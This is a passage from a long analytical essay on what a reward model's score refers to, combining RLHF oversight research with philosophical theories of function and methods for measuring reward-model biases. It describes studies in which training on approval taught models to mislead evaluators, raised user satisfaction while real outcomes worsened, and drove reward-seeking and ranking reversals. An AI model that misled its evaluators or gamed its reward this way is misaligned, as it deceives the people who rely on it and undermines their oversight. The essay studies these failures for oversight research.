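Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting each label as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If she approved of a clip because she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval counts in favor of grasping, whether or not the hand had grasped it. They represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present. Suppose she gives accuracy a weight of a and fluency a weight of f. If she believes that every fluent answer is accurate and every clumsy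 one is inaccurate, we can infer only the sum a + f from her choices. Her judgment of a single answer that she recognizes as fluent but wrong would let us separate the two weights. Fluent errors that she doesn't notice wouldn't help, however many there were, because she would still believe that those answers were accurate.

This is the most direct answer to the distality problem so far. It treats the evaluator's judgment as being about the canal rather than her screen, and uses the content of that judgment to interpret her label. But the developer needs to know what evaluators believed as well as what they chose, and Lang and Forré make only a preliminary proposal for getting this information from pretrained models.

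### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on approval makes people worse at judging its answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

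| Setting | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model's answers improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

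In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, without using a reward model. They chose simple tests because their evaluators tended to write simple tests themselves. This reward correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

The experiment used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards, and later work disputes how much it showed about ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts 2026) reports that the reward models for the story task never received the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The policy received only the story's opening. By another language model's estimate, about 86 to 88% of these openings didn't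 contain enough information to determine the answer, so the policy could seldom learn to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They examined only one of the three settings in this way and did not repeat the study with people. In a reply included in the forum version of the post, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, members of the original team defend the missing story as a realistic model of people without time to check long sources. They add that several popular training tools also cut long texts.

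The error rates still measure how real people judged these models' answers, but it is less certain that ordinary training would produce such models. The dispute also suggests that the outcome depends heavily on where the link between truth and reward breaks. A reward model without the story can score an argument's wording and persuasiveness but has almost no way to score its truth. When Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model access to the story, the same kind of preference training raised accuracy.

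Other work supports the general concern, mostly with simulated evaluators. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on a language model's ratings of each conversation. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on price. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of purchases fell below zero. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after similar training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but unverified claims and three other kinds of misleading language became more common. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users'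 feedback.

### Reporting the facts or predicting the evaluator

A model may know more than its evaluators, as when its base model has learned the canal's date and the evaluators haven't. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of getting such information out of the model "eliciting latent knowledge". As Lang and colleagues describe the idea, people who see only part of what happens could give accurate feedback if they could ask the AI system about the rest.

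In a thought experiment, one system guards a diamond and a second model, the reporter, uses the system's internal information to answer people's questions. Developers train the reporter on cases where people know the answers. A reporter that states the facts would do well on these cases, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera feed would believe. Their answers would differ only where the person is wrong. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter would answer that the diamond was gone, and the second would answer that it was safe.

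A reward model may likewise predict either the property itself or evaluators' beliefs about it, and training can favor the beliefs. Suppose that evaluators choose the accurate answer in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and that their 50 mistakes follow a pattern, such as trust in fluent prose. A score that depends only on accuracy can at best give every accurate answer a 95% chance of winning, for an average loss of about 0.20. A score that also predicts the mistakes could bring the loss close to zero. If the developer removes the 50 mistaken labels, both kinds of score fit the remaining data equally well, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias.

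Lang and colleagues describe eliciting latent knowledge as unsolved, and a result from Wen and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to look for flawed programs. Similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on Wen and colleagues' model the probe did little better than guessing. Their model may have had no internal record of whether its programs worked, in which case there was no knowledge to elicit.

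### Treating means as ends

The chain so far ends at accuracy, but people usually want accurate answers as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that knew she cared about health could look for healthier ice cream, while one that took vegetables to be her goal would cook more of them.

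They show how serious this confusion can be with a three-state environment. The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the instrumental state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step.

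With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. Its average reward is (−1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.97, which is the best possible. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state M/20 = 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, continuing to move would earn an average of (5 + 100) / 102 ≈ 1.03, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 at every step. The trained agent therefore stays there forever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

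Preference training can produce this kind of error. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a stretch of behavior partly by where it leads, and so like a step into the instrumental state because the terminal state comes next. If the developer instead assumes that people judge only the rewards within the stretch, and people compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. With the numbers above, the instrumental state would score about 97 points more than the common state and the terminal state about 99 points more, so the score would hardly distinguish being about to reach the goal from reaching it.

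Christiano and colleagues saw a harmless version of this in 2017. Their learned reward model rewarded behavior that usually precedes high reward, and they suggest this may be why some robots did slightly better than with the true reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the harm arises when the agent can rarely reach a highly rewarded goal but can easily repeat a means that is unrewarding in itself. They prove theorems only for the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends less neatly.

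A question-answering assistant could meet these conditions if it can search for sources before it replies. Evaluators may approve of each search because searching usually leads to an accurate answer. If the score then rewards searching for its own sake, a policy could keep collecting sources and never give the date. Accuracy may also be only a means to what the user wants, since the user might need the date to finish a school essay. A developer who intends the score to refer to accuracy has therefore chosen an intermediate step in a longer series of means and ends.

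### Which links the remedies can tell apart

Giving evaluators more time and better sources separates a quick impression from a considered judgment. With a reference book beside her, the evaluator will probably reject the paragraph that dates the canal to 1859, so her labels will no longer match how convincing a paragraph seems at first sight. This helps a great deal in practice, but it can't separate accuracy from agreement with the book, just as ideal conditions can't in a dispositional definition. Even the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' story task came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so strictly the experiment compared hurried readers with unhurried ones.

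Additional viewpoints can help more, because one trick is unlikely to work from every angle. A second camera beside the robot would show the gap between hand and object. For the assistant, evaluators could use different reference books, so that a misprint in one wouldn't affect all the labels. The different ways of reaching a judgment would then have only the fact in common. Dretske made a similar suggestion about animals that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ways to detect it.

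The score may still refer to looking right from all the viewpoints in the training data. Repeatedly adding viewpoints and retraining makes this less plausible, because no fixed list of appearances then fits the whole history of the labels. Once the model is frozen, however, the list is fixed too. Lang and Forré's condition also implies that viewpoints help only if they change what evaluators believe, so ten cameras behind the robot's hand would be no better than one.

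Checking outcomes can show whether a response achieved its purpose, as well as whether the facts match how they appeared. Liang and colleagues changed their shopping experiment so that evaluators learned what happened after the purchase before giving a rating. An evaluator who knows that the product lacks the feature she needed doesn't have to rely on the assistant's description of it. With this change, the true value of purchases rose during training along with satisfaction. In a separate study with real people, assistants trained this way also gave participants better results and left them more satisfied.

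But a language model simulated these outcomes during training. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do little harm because they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. Even so, the score may refer to purchases that the simulator predicts will be good rather than to purchases that are good. Real outcomes avoid this problem, but someone still has to observe them. Running tests on a program gives a checkable result, but the program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Many questions put to an assistant, such as when a canal opened, have no later outcome that would expose a wrong answer.

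Even if a developer combined all three remedies, the labels would still fit both "accurate" and "would seem accurate after every check we made", because no label can reflect an error that every check missed. The developer has a reason to prefer "accurate", since they made the checks to learn about canals rather than about the checks themselves. But this reason concerns the purpose of the labels, and more labels would not provide it.

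## Using training and use to say what the score is for

On functional accounts of reference, a signal refers to what it is supposed to indicate. Most defenders of these accounts explain "supposed to" by history. Roughly, an item's function is what earlier items of its type did that explains why the type survived. An item can have a function of this kind, called an etiological function, even if it can't perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin although it can't secrete any. Similarly, a reward model's score could have the function of indicating accuracy even if it indicates accuracy badly.

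### How Millikan, Neander and Shea allow for error

In Ruth Millikan's theory, one system, the producer, makes a representation, and another, the consumer, responds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a beaver that slaps its tail on the water, which makes nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and wasted energy when there wasn't. The splash means danger at that place and time because the match between splashes and danger explains why diving was useful. A splash without danger is a misrepresentation. Such false alarms can be common, as long as splashes matched danger often enough for diving to help overall.

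Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. For Millikan, the frog's internal signal means frog food, since food explains why snapping kept frogs alive. Neander objects that evolution can't have selected the frog's visual system for detecting nutritional value, because it can't detect it. She argues that evolution selected the system for responding to small, dark, moving things, and that the signal therefore means those things. If someone tosses a dark pellet past the frog, the signal is wrong on Millikan's account but right on Neander's. On Neander's account, the signal is wrong when brain damage makes the frog snap at an experimenter's hand. Light from a fly also causes the signal, but Neander says the signal doesn't mean the light, because responding to the light was only a means of responding to the fly.

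For Nicholas Shea, a system's functions are outcomes that it produces in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Evolution, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must also have stabilized the outcome, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. An internal state represents the feature of the world whose correlation with the state helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. The state misrepresents if it occurs without that feature.

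### Three histories of one score

These theories are mainly about animals, and Neander limits hers to perception, so applying them to reward models extends them. The reward model for the question-answering assistant has at least three histories that could give its score a function.

Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, kept changes that helped predict the labels. Whether this is selection is debatable, because gradient descent modifies a single set of parameters, with no competing variants. But on several of these theories, learning can also give something a function. If gradient descent does this, the score's function is to predict evaluators' choices, and the score refers to the property of being the answer they would choose.

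Developers also select among finished models. Suppose they train 20 reward models that predict the labels equally well, and keep the one that does best on factual questions with checked answers. This is closer to natural selection, since they keep one variant because of what it does. The chosen model's score refers to accuracy or, more strictly, to agreement with the answer key.

The developers then use the score to train policies. On Millikan's account, the training algorithm is the score's consumer, because it responds to a high score by making the answer more likely. Suppose the company has used the same reward model for several versions of the assistant because each version kept its users. The score then refers to whatever explains that success, perhaps that users were still satisfied with high-scoring answers after acting on them.

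We can reach three different verdicts on the same scores, depending on which of these histories we use. Suppose evaluators would choose the paragraph that wrongly dates the canal to 1859 over a curt "1869". Users also dislike curt answers, but they later lose marks on an essay because of the wrong date.

| History | What the score refers to | High score for the wrong paragraph | High score for the curt right answer |
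|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on labels | Being the answer evaluators would choose | Correct | Mistake |
| Selection on a factual benchmark | Accuracy | Mistake | Correct |
| Use in training policies | Satisfying users after they act on the answer | Mistake | Mistake |

An etiological function depends on why something is still around. Only the benchmark explains why the developers kept this model, because the 19 they rejected predicted the labels just as well. This holds even though gradient descent matters far more than the benchmark in terms of how much each shaped the model. The 100,000 labels could supply up to 100,000 bits of information, while choosing one model out of 20 supplies at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

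The histories can also form a single chain, as in an antelope example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Neander. A change in the antelopes' hemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them climb to higher ground, where richer pasture improved their health. Each step contributed to the selection of the new hemoglobin, so each could be its function. Likewise, the reward model responds to features of the text, and so predicts labels, does well on the benchmark and produces policies that retain users. On Neander's account, the function is an early step in such a chain, while on Millikan's it is a late one.

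If we choose the early step, few scores count as wrong. In the model whose score is 0.5 × accurate + 1.5 × long, training kept a response to accuracy and a stronger response to length. Neander's account would probably give the score the mixed content "long and, to a lesser degree, accurate", much like "small, dark and moving". The paragraph with the wrong date is long, so its high score would be correct under that content. The score would be wrong only in odder cases, such as when a short meaningless string triggers the response to length.

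Millikan's account allows much more error, perhaps too much. Paul Pietroski objects to it with a story about color-blind creatures called the kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state and climb a hill each morning to see something red. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley, and the mutation spreads only because of this. On Millikan's account, the state means that the place is free of snorf. Pietroski thinks it means red, since a kimu would walk up to a red flag even among the snorf.

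A reward model that responds only to length could be in the same situation. Suppose the developers kept it because long answers happened to be accurate in their tests. On Millikan's account, its score can refer to accuracy, and a policy that pads its wrong answers exploits a score that misrepresents those answers as accurate. Someone with Pietroski's intuition would reply that the score is about length. Millikan argues that a signal need not represent the property that causes it. Otherwise a tortoise couldn't represent its food as food, because it can't see that a plant is nutritious.

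Her account also gives the developer a reason to say that the score refers to being accurate, rather than to seeming accurate after every check the developer made. A date that passes every check but is wrong doesn't help a student whose teacher has a better source, just as light doesn't feed a frog. If the assistant succeeded because its dates were right, the score refers to accuracy. The developer loses this reason if the assistant succeeded because users were pleased, whether or not the dates were right.

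Other critics object that Millikan's method makes contents too specific. An infected fly doesn't benefit a frog, so by her method the frog's signal should mean "food that isn't infected". Similarly, if the reward model has worked only with policies that stayed close to their starting point, its score might mean "accurate, and from a policy that hasn't moved far". Millikan replies that a signal can have such a content only if its producer is sensitive to signs of the extra condition. This reply seems to work here, because a single prompt and answer usually contain few signs of how far the policy has moved.

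On Shea's account, what the score refers to depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the system is the reward model alone, learning has stabilized the prediction of labels, and the score refers to evaluators' choices. If the system is the whole training setup, which developers designed to produce accurate assistants, the score is an internal state that may refer to accuracy. Landau and Keren conclude from Shea's work that we can't tell what a network represents without studying how its components interact to carry out a task. The same reasoning suggests looking beyond the reward model to whatever uses its score.

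### Deployment functions and a reused reward model

A developer may care more about what the score is for now than about how it arose. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside AI models, should rely on deployment functions instead of training history. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, it has that function even if it was trained to predict text.

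A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's function, even if the system's engineers don't know this. The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form structures that resist fractures. The Romans wanted durable concrete, so forming these structures was the minerals' function, even though the Romans knew nothing about them.

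Both etiological and deployment functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. The abstract recommends deployment functions because researchers usually look inside a model to predict or fix its failures at the tasks people now give it, which may differ from its training task.

Suppose a second team takes the assistant's reward model and, without retraining it, uses it to find encyclopedia entries that are too short to publish. The model does this well because it mostly rewards length. If it gives a high score to a long entry with a wrong date, that score is correct for the second team, since the entry is long enough, but a mistake for the first team. The training history is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

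This result seems right for an artifact, and Millikan could accept something like it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that when someone uses a screwdriver to drive a particular screw, the screwdriver inherits the function of driving that screw from the user's intention. The second team's intention could give the score a new function in the same way, alongside any function it has from training.

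However, a third team might use the score to detect lies, even though it does so no better than chance. By the definition for whole systems, the team's intention would be enough to give the model the function of detecting lies, and its useless scores would be misrepresentations. The definition for components is stricter because a component has to contribute something, but this makes it hard to say what happens when the component stops contributing. As long as most long answers are accurate, the part of the network that responds to length helps to pick out accurate answers. Once the policy makes every answer long, that part no longer helps. According to the abstract, a component malfunctions if it fails to make its "characteristic contribution". To say what this part's characteristic contribution was, we may have to look back to when length and accuracy were correlated. That would make history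 relevant again, though it would be the history of the model's use.

How a reward model is used determines whether a score counts as an error, and its training history can explain why the error happened. If people use the model to find accurate answers, the paragraph's high score is an error. A developer who knows that evaluators had three minutes and seldom checked dates can see why it occurred and which other answers may have the same problem.

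### A reward model without a history

Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by an accidental collision of particles. Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But neither evolution nor learning produced Swampman, so on a standard etiological account his brain states have no functions and his thoughts are about nothing. Many people find this hard to accept.

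An ordinary copy of a reward model's weights is different, because it results from the original's training and can plausibly share its functions. A true parallel would be an identical file that a random number generator produced by chance. For a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters, the file has 112 billion bits, so the chance is one in 2 to the power of 112 billion. This swamp model would score every answer exactly as the trained model does, but on the etiological accounts its scores would refer to nothing, and its high score for the paragraph with the wrong date would not be a mistake.

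The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Millikan and Neander hold that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is false. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but no such water was possible, because water is H₂O. Likewise, if representation is by nature historical, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible. David Papineau replies that the theory concerns only the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman is no counterexample. Peter Schulte objects that admitting such a Swampman is even possible conflicts with the aim of reducing representation to functions. Other philosophers define functions without history, for example by what would contribute to an organism's fitness.

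The etiological verdict is easier to accept for a score than for Swampman. People resist it in his case partly because of consciousness, since it is hard to believe that he could see red without it seeming to him that something is red. Few people would have this worry about a reward model. But the swamp model would be just as useful to a developer as the trained one. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a speaker named Ramana considers swamp hearts, which pump like ordinary hearts. He thinks that denying them the function of pumping misses why we care about functions. The philosopher Rosa Cao adds that historical accounts fit poorly with cognitive science and neuroscience, where researchers freely posit representations.

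The swamp model would get a deployment function as soon as someone used it to score answers. On Shea's account, it could get one by design or, perhaps, after good results had led developers to keep using it. A more realistic problem arises when someone downloads a weights file with no record of how the model was trained. On an etiological account, the model's scores may well refer to something, but the user might be unable to find out what.

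### Whether AI systems need a different theory

The theories so far began with people and animals. Cappelen and Dever adapted such theories to AI systems in their earlier book. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they consider whether an AI system might represent things we have no words for, and whether what makes its states represent those things might differ from what gives human words their meaning. They argue that even human words could have got their meaning in another way. For example, a name refers through a causal chain partly because we care about where our use of the name came from, and we could have behaved differently.

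A reward model's score may follow a mixture of features that matches no English word. Cappelen and Dever call such content alien. They note that we could define a word, "gloobish", as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", but this would tell us almost nothing about the feature. A developer who defines a good answer as whatever scores highly has the same problem. Another option is to find one of our own concepts that resembles or overlaps with the alien one. The developer would then ask how closely the score's property resembles accuracy, and in which cases they differ.

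A new theory of what fixes content must explain why the facts it picks out would determine content at all. In an example from Cappelen and Dever, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their meanings from the positions of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever reply that Alex has to show why the crystals would determine a meaning. They suggest looking at what contents are for. For an imagined AI system that guides the economy, the right theory would attribute contents that help us assess how well the system does its job.

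By analogy, a theory for reward models should explain how scores guide a policy's training and what counts as that guidance going wrong. A parameter's position in a computer's memory explains neither, just as the crystals don't explain what a rock means. The role of scores in producing answers that people rely on might explain both, but a theory based on that role would be quite close to Millikan's. Cappelen and Dever call much of their discussion exploratory and argue only that alien contents are possible.

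### What the policy takes from the score

Even if the score refers to accuracy, the policy's answers need not be about accuracy. For example, "The canal opened in 1869" is about a canal and a year. But accuracy might become the policy's function, meaning the policy is supposed to give accurate answers, or it might become a goal the policy pursues.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that RLHF can give a language model the function of stating truths. They distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. Evaluators usually follow norms that include truthfulness, so training partly rewards answers for matching the facts. If the trained model then wrongly dates the canal's opening to 1859, it misrepresents when the canal opened. The model can have this function without performing it reliably. Similarly, a prey animal's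 alarm response has the function of detecting predators even though it often reacts to ones that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator.

The argument moves rather quickly from the evaluators' norms to what training rewards. During reinforcement learning, the policy's updates depend on the score, and the evaluators are no longer involved. If the policy's function is whatever this process reinforced, then under the formula above, which gives more points for length than for accuracy, its function is mostly to write long answers. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while correctness barely changed, which suggests that the rewarded behavior can depart from the evaluators' norms in practice.

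Coelho Mollo and Millière get better support from Millikan's idea that a new item can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. A badly cut key is still supposed to open its lock, because the machine that cut it has the function of making keys that fit. Similarly, if the training procedure has the function of producing accurate assistants, the policy is supposed to be accurate even where training on the score made it inaccurate. But the policy's function then comes from the procedure, and the policy could have it even if the score referred to length.

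The policy's function doesn't show that it has a corresponding goal, so what it pursues is a separate question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines a reward-seeking policy as one that acts on its beliefs about the grader. We could therefore test for reward-seeking with a feature that training never rewarded. Suppose the developer trains the policy further on articles claiming that the reward model favors answers that mention a bird. If the policy then starts mentioning birds in its answers about canals, a habit of writing long answers would not explain the change.

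Reading about birds might have made the policy more likely to write about them, so this result alone would not show that the policy pursues whatever scores highly. The developer could check this by giving another copy of the policy a set of articles that mention birds just as often but claim that the reward model penalizes mentioning them. If that copy avoided mentioning birds, the number of mentions in the articles would not explain the difference between the two copies.

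Even then, the policy would be following a description of the reward model, and in this example the description is false. A policy that pursued high scores themselves should stop mentioning birds once it had good evidence that this didn't raise the score, and should adopt features that it learned did raise it.

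## Changing one feature of an output at a time

A real reward model has no short formula such as 0.5 × accurate + 1.5 × long, so a developer has to find out by experiment how much each feature contributes to the score. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a feature, such as length.
2. Make pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ in this feature alone.
3. Ask evaluators whether anything else differs, and discard the pairs in which something does.
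4. Score both answers, ask evaluators which one they prefer, and compare the results.

Suppose that in 200 pairs, the longer answer scores higher 180 times, but evaluators prefer it only 90 times. Length then raises the score much more often than it raises evaluators' approval. Without the evaluators' preferences, the developer would know that length raises the score but not whether people also prefer longer answers.

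### How imperfect pairs mislead

Developers usually ask a language model to make the pairs by rewriting answers, but the model often changes more than they asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) discusses a rewriter that corrects typos whatever the instruction. Suppose that length adds 1.5 points to a score, typos lower it by 0.3 points, and all the original answers contain typos. If the rewriter lengthens a short answer, the score rises by 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 points. If it shortens a long one, the score falls by 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 points, so neither change matches the 1.5-point effect of length.

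Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. The rewriter lengthens a short answer, then shortens the result, and the developer compares the two rewrites. Neither rewrite has typos, so their scores differ by 1.5. Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right average effect if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the change, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature.

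The first assumption could easily fail for the Suez Canal question. To turn "1869" into a paragraph, the rewriter has to add facts, and it may get some of them wrong. Then shortening the paragraph removes these errors, so they appear in only one of the two rewrites and their effect doesn't cancel out.

Reber and colleagues also point out that the instruction partly determines which feature is tested. "Make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" may produce different rewrites. A rewriter can also lengthen an answer by explaining more, repeating itself or adding pleasantries. A reward model might reward the first and penalize the others, so the measured "effect of length" would depend on how the rewriter added length.

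Accuracy is harder to change on its own than length. The cleanest comparison would change the facts and keep the text the same, as when an election makes an answer about the current prime minister out of date. But a frozen reward model that processes only text must give the answer the same score before and after the election, so the developer has to change the words, for example by replacing the correct date, 1869, with 1859. If the score falls, the model is sensitive to some difference between the two dates, but that could be agreement with the text its base model was trained on. To distinguish accuracy from agreement with that text, the developer would need questions that most written sources get wrong.

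### Comparing scores with evaluators' choices

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison to test four reward models and three general language models acting as judges. It tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, and flattery or excessive agreement with the user, using 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers made the pairs by rewriting each answer twice. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

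Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for lists, which people also tended to like. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with them in many individual pairs. A model and a group of people can choose one kind of answer equally often without choosing it in the same pairs. For example, if each chooses the longer answer in 60% of pairs, independently of the other, they will disagree in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of pairs. A developer should therefore compare their choices pair by pair.

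Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, evaluators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. These tendencies are modest, and the reward models seem to have amplified some of them. In the test pairs, the five features' correlation with choices averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. With 100 pairs per feature, the results for single features are rather uncertain, but the difference between people and models is large.

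### Length, doubt, agreement, order and style in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models. Four were at or near the top of a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2, and the fifth was an older model based on the DeBERTa network. The researchers judged the results by standards they chose instead of by evaluators' preferences. For length, the standard was that a correct answer should still outscore an incorrect one after being made wordier.

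The experiment used school mathematics problems, which have checkable answers. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words), and then a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). The table shows how often the correct solution outscored the wrong one. The last column shows the result for wordy solutions after a correction to the reward model.

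| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution wordy | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually gave the correct one a higher score when it was much longer. The four newer models penalized wordiness instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Part of the penalty may be for muddled writing rather than length, since a language model asked to pad a solution can also make it less clear.

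This result also shows why a developer should not rely on correlations. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, these four models' scores correlate positively with length (between 0.27 and 0.47). A developer who looked only at those correlations might conclude that the models reward length, and so correct them in the wrong direction for mathematics.

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. By their standard, a correct answer without the phrase should score highest, followed by a correct answer with it, a wrong answer with it, and a wrong answer without it, with ties allowed. A score that referred only to accuracy would meet this standard, because adding the phrase would not change an answer's score. But adding it to the correct answer increased how often that answer lost to a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points.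 On the mathematics questions, the four newer models scored a wrong answer higher with the phrase than without it less than 6% of the time.

The next test added a user's opinion to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is 1859." Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so the test compared which answer ranked first under each prompt. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, that answer ranked first between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate was for DeBERTa, but much of that effect may come from any change to the prompt rather than from deference to the user. When the user suggested the right answer, which DeBERTa had already ranked first, it still ranked another answer higher about 40% of the time.

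Reordering the options listed in the prompt also affected the results. DeBERTa favored answers listed last, and the other models favored those listed first. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points in mathematics depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but by less than 2 points on a test of general knowledge.

For writing style, Fein and colleagues used a correlation instead of pairs. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the answer's score. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. This is weaker evidence than the other results, because text typical of that model may also have better content.

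The correction works on the reward model's final internal state, which is a long list of numbers. For length, Fein and colleagues averaged this state over wordy correct solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from every state h:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4). Whatever the model had encoded along p no longer affects the score.

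The correction removed most of the length effect in three of the four newer models and almost all of the average penalty for doubt. It reduced the effect of order in only some models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing a bias therefore doesn't necessarily make a score much better at finding correct answers. This was clearest in the DeBERTa model, which was back at chance without its response to length.

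The same correction failed for agreement with the user. In mathematics, it raised the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. On problems the model would otherwise have got wrong, it cut the rate at which the model accepted right suggestions from 96% to 28%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the model encodes useful agreement with users who are right and harmful agreement with users who are wrong along overlapping directions.

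### Searching for a change that reverses the ranking

A developer can also search for small changes that make a reward model reverse its ranking of two answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability as a case where a change that preserves meaning switches the reward model's preference but not people's. One of its methods finds the words that most influence the score and has a language model replace them with near-synonyms, repeating until the ranking flips. Another adds a stock phrase to each answer. For example, the better answer gets a warning that it may be misleading, and the worse one gets a sentence calling it helpful and safe.

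Such a search shows that a reversal exists, but not how often one would occur by chance. The reversal still matters if a developer plans to train a policy on the score, because training also searches for outputs that score well. It is more doubtful that the changes preserve meaning. A warning that an answer may be misleading is a claim about that answer, and it gives a reader who trusts it a reason to choose the other answer. A reversal counts as instability under the definition only if people's preference stays the same.

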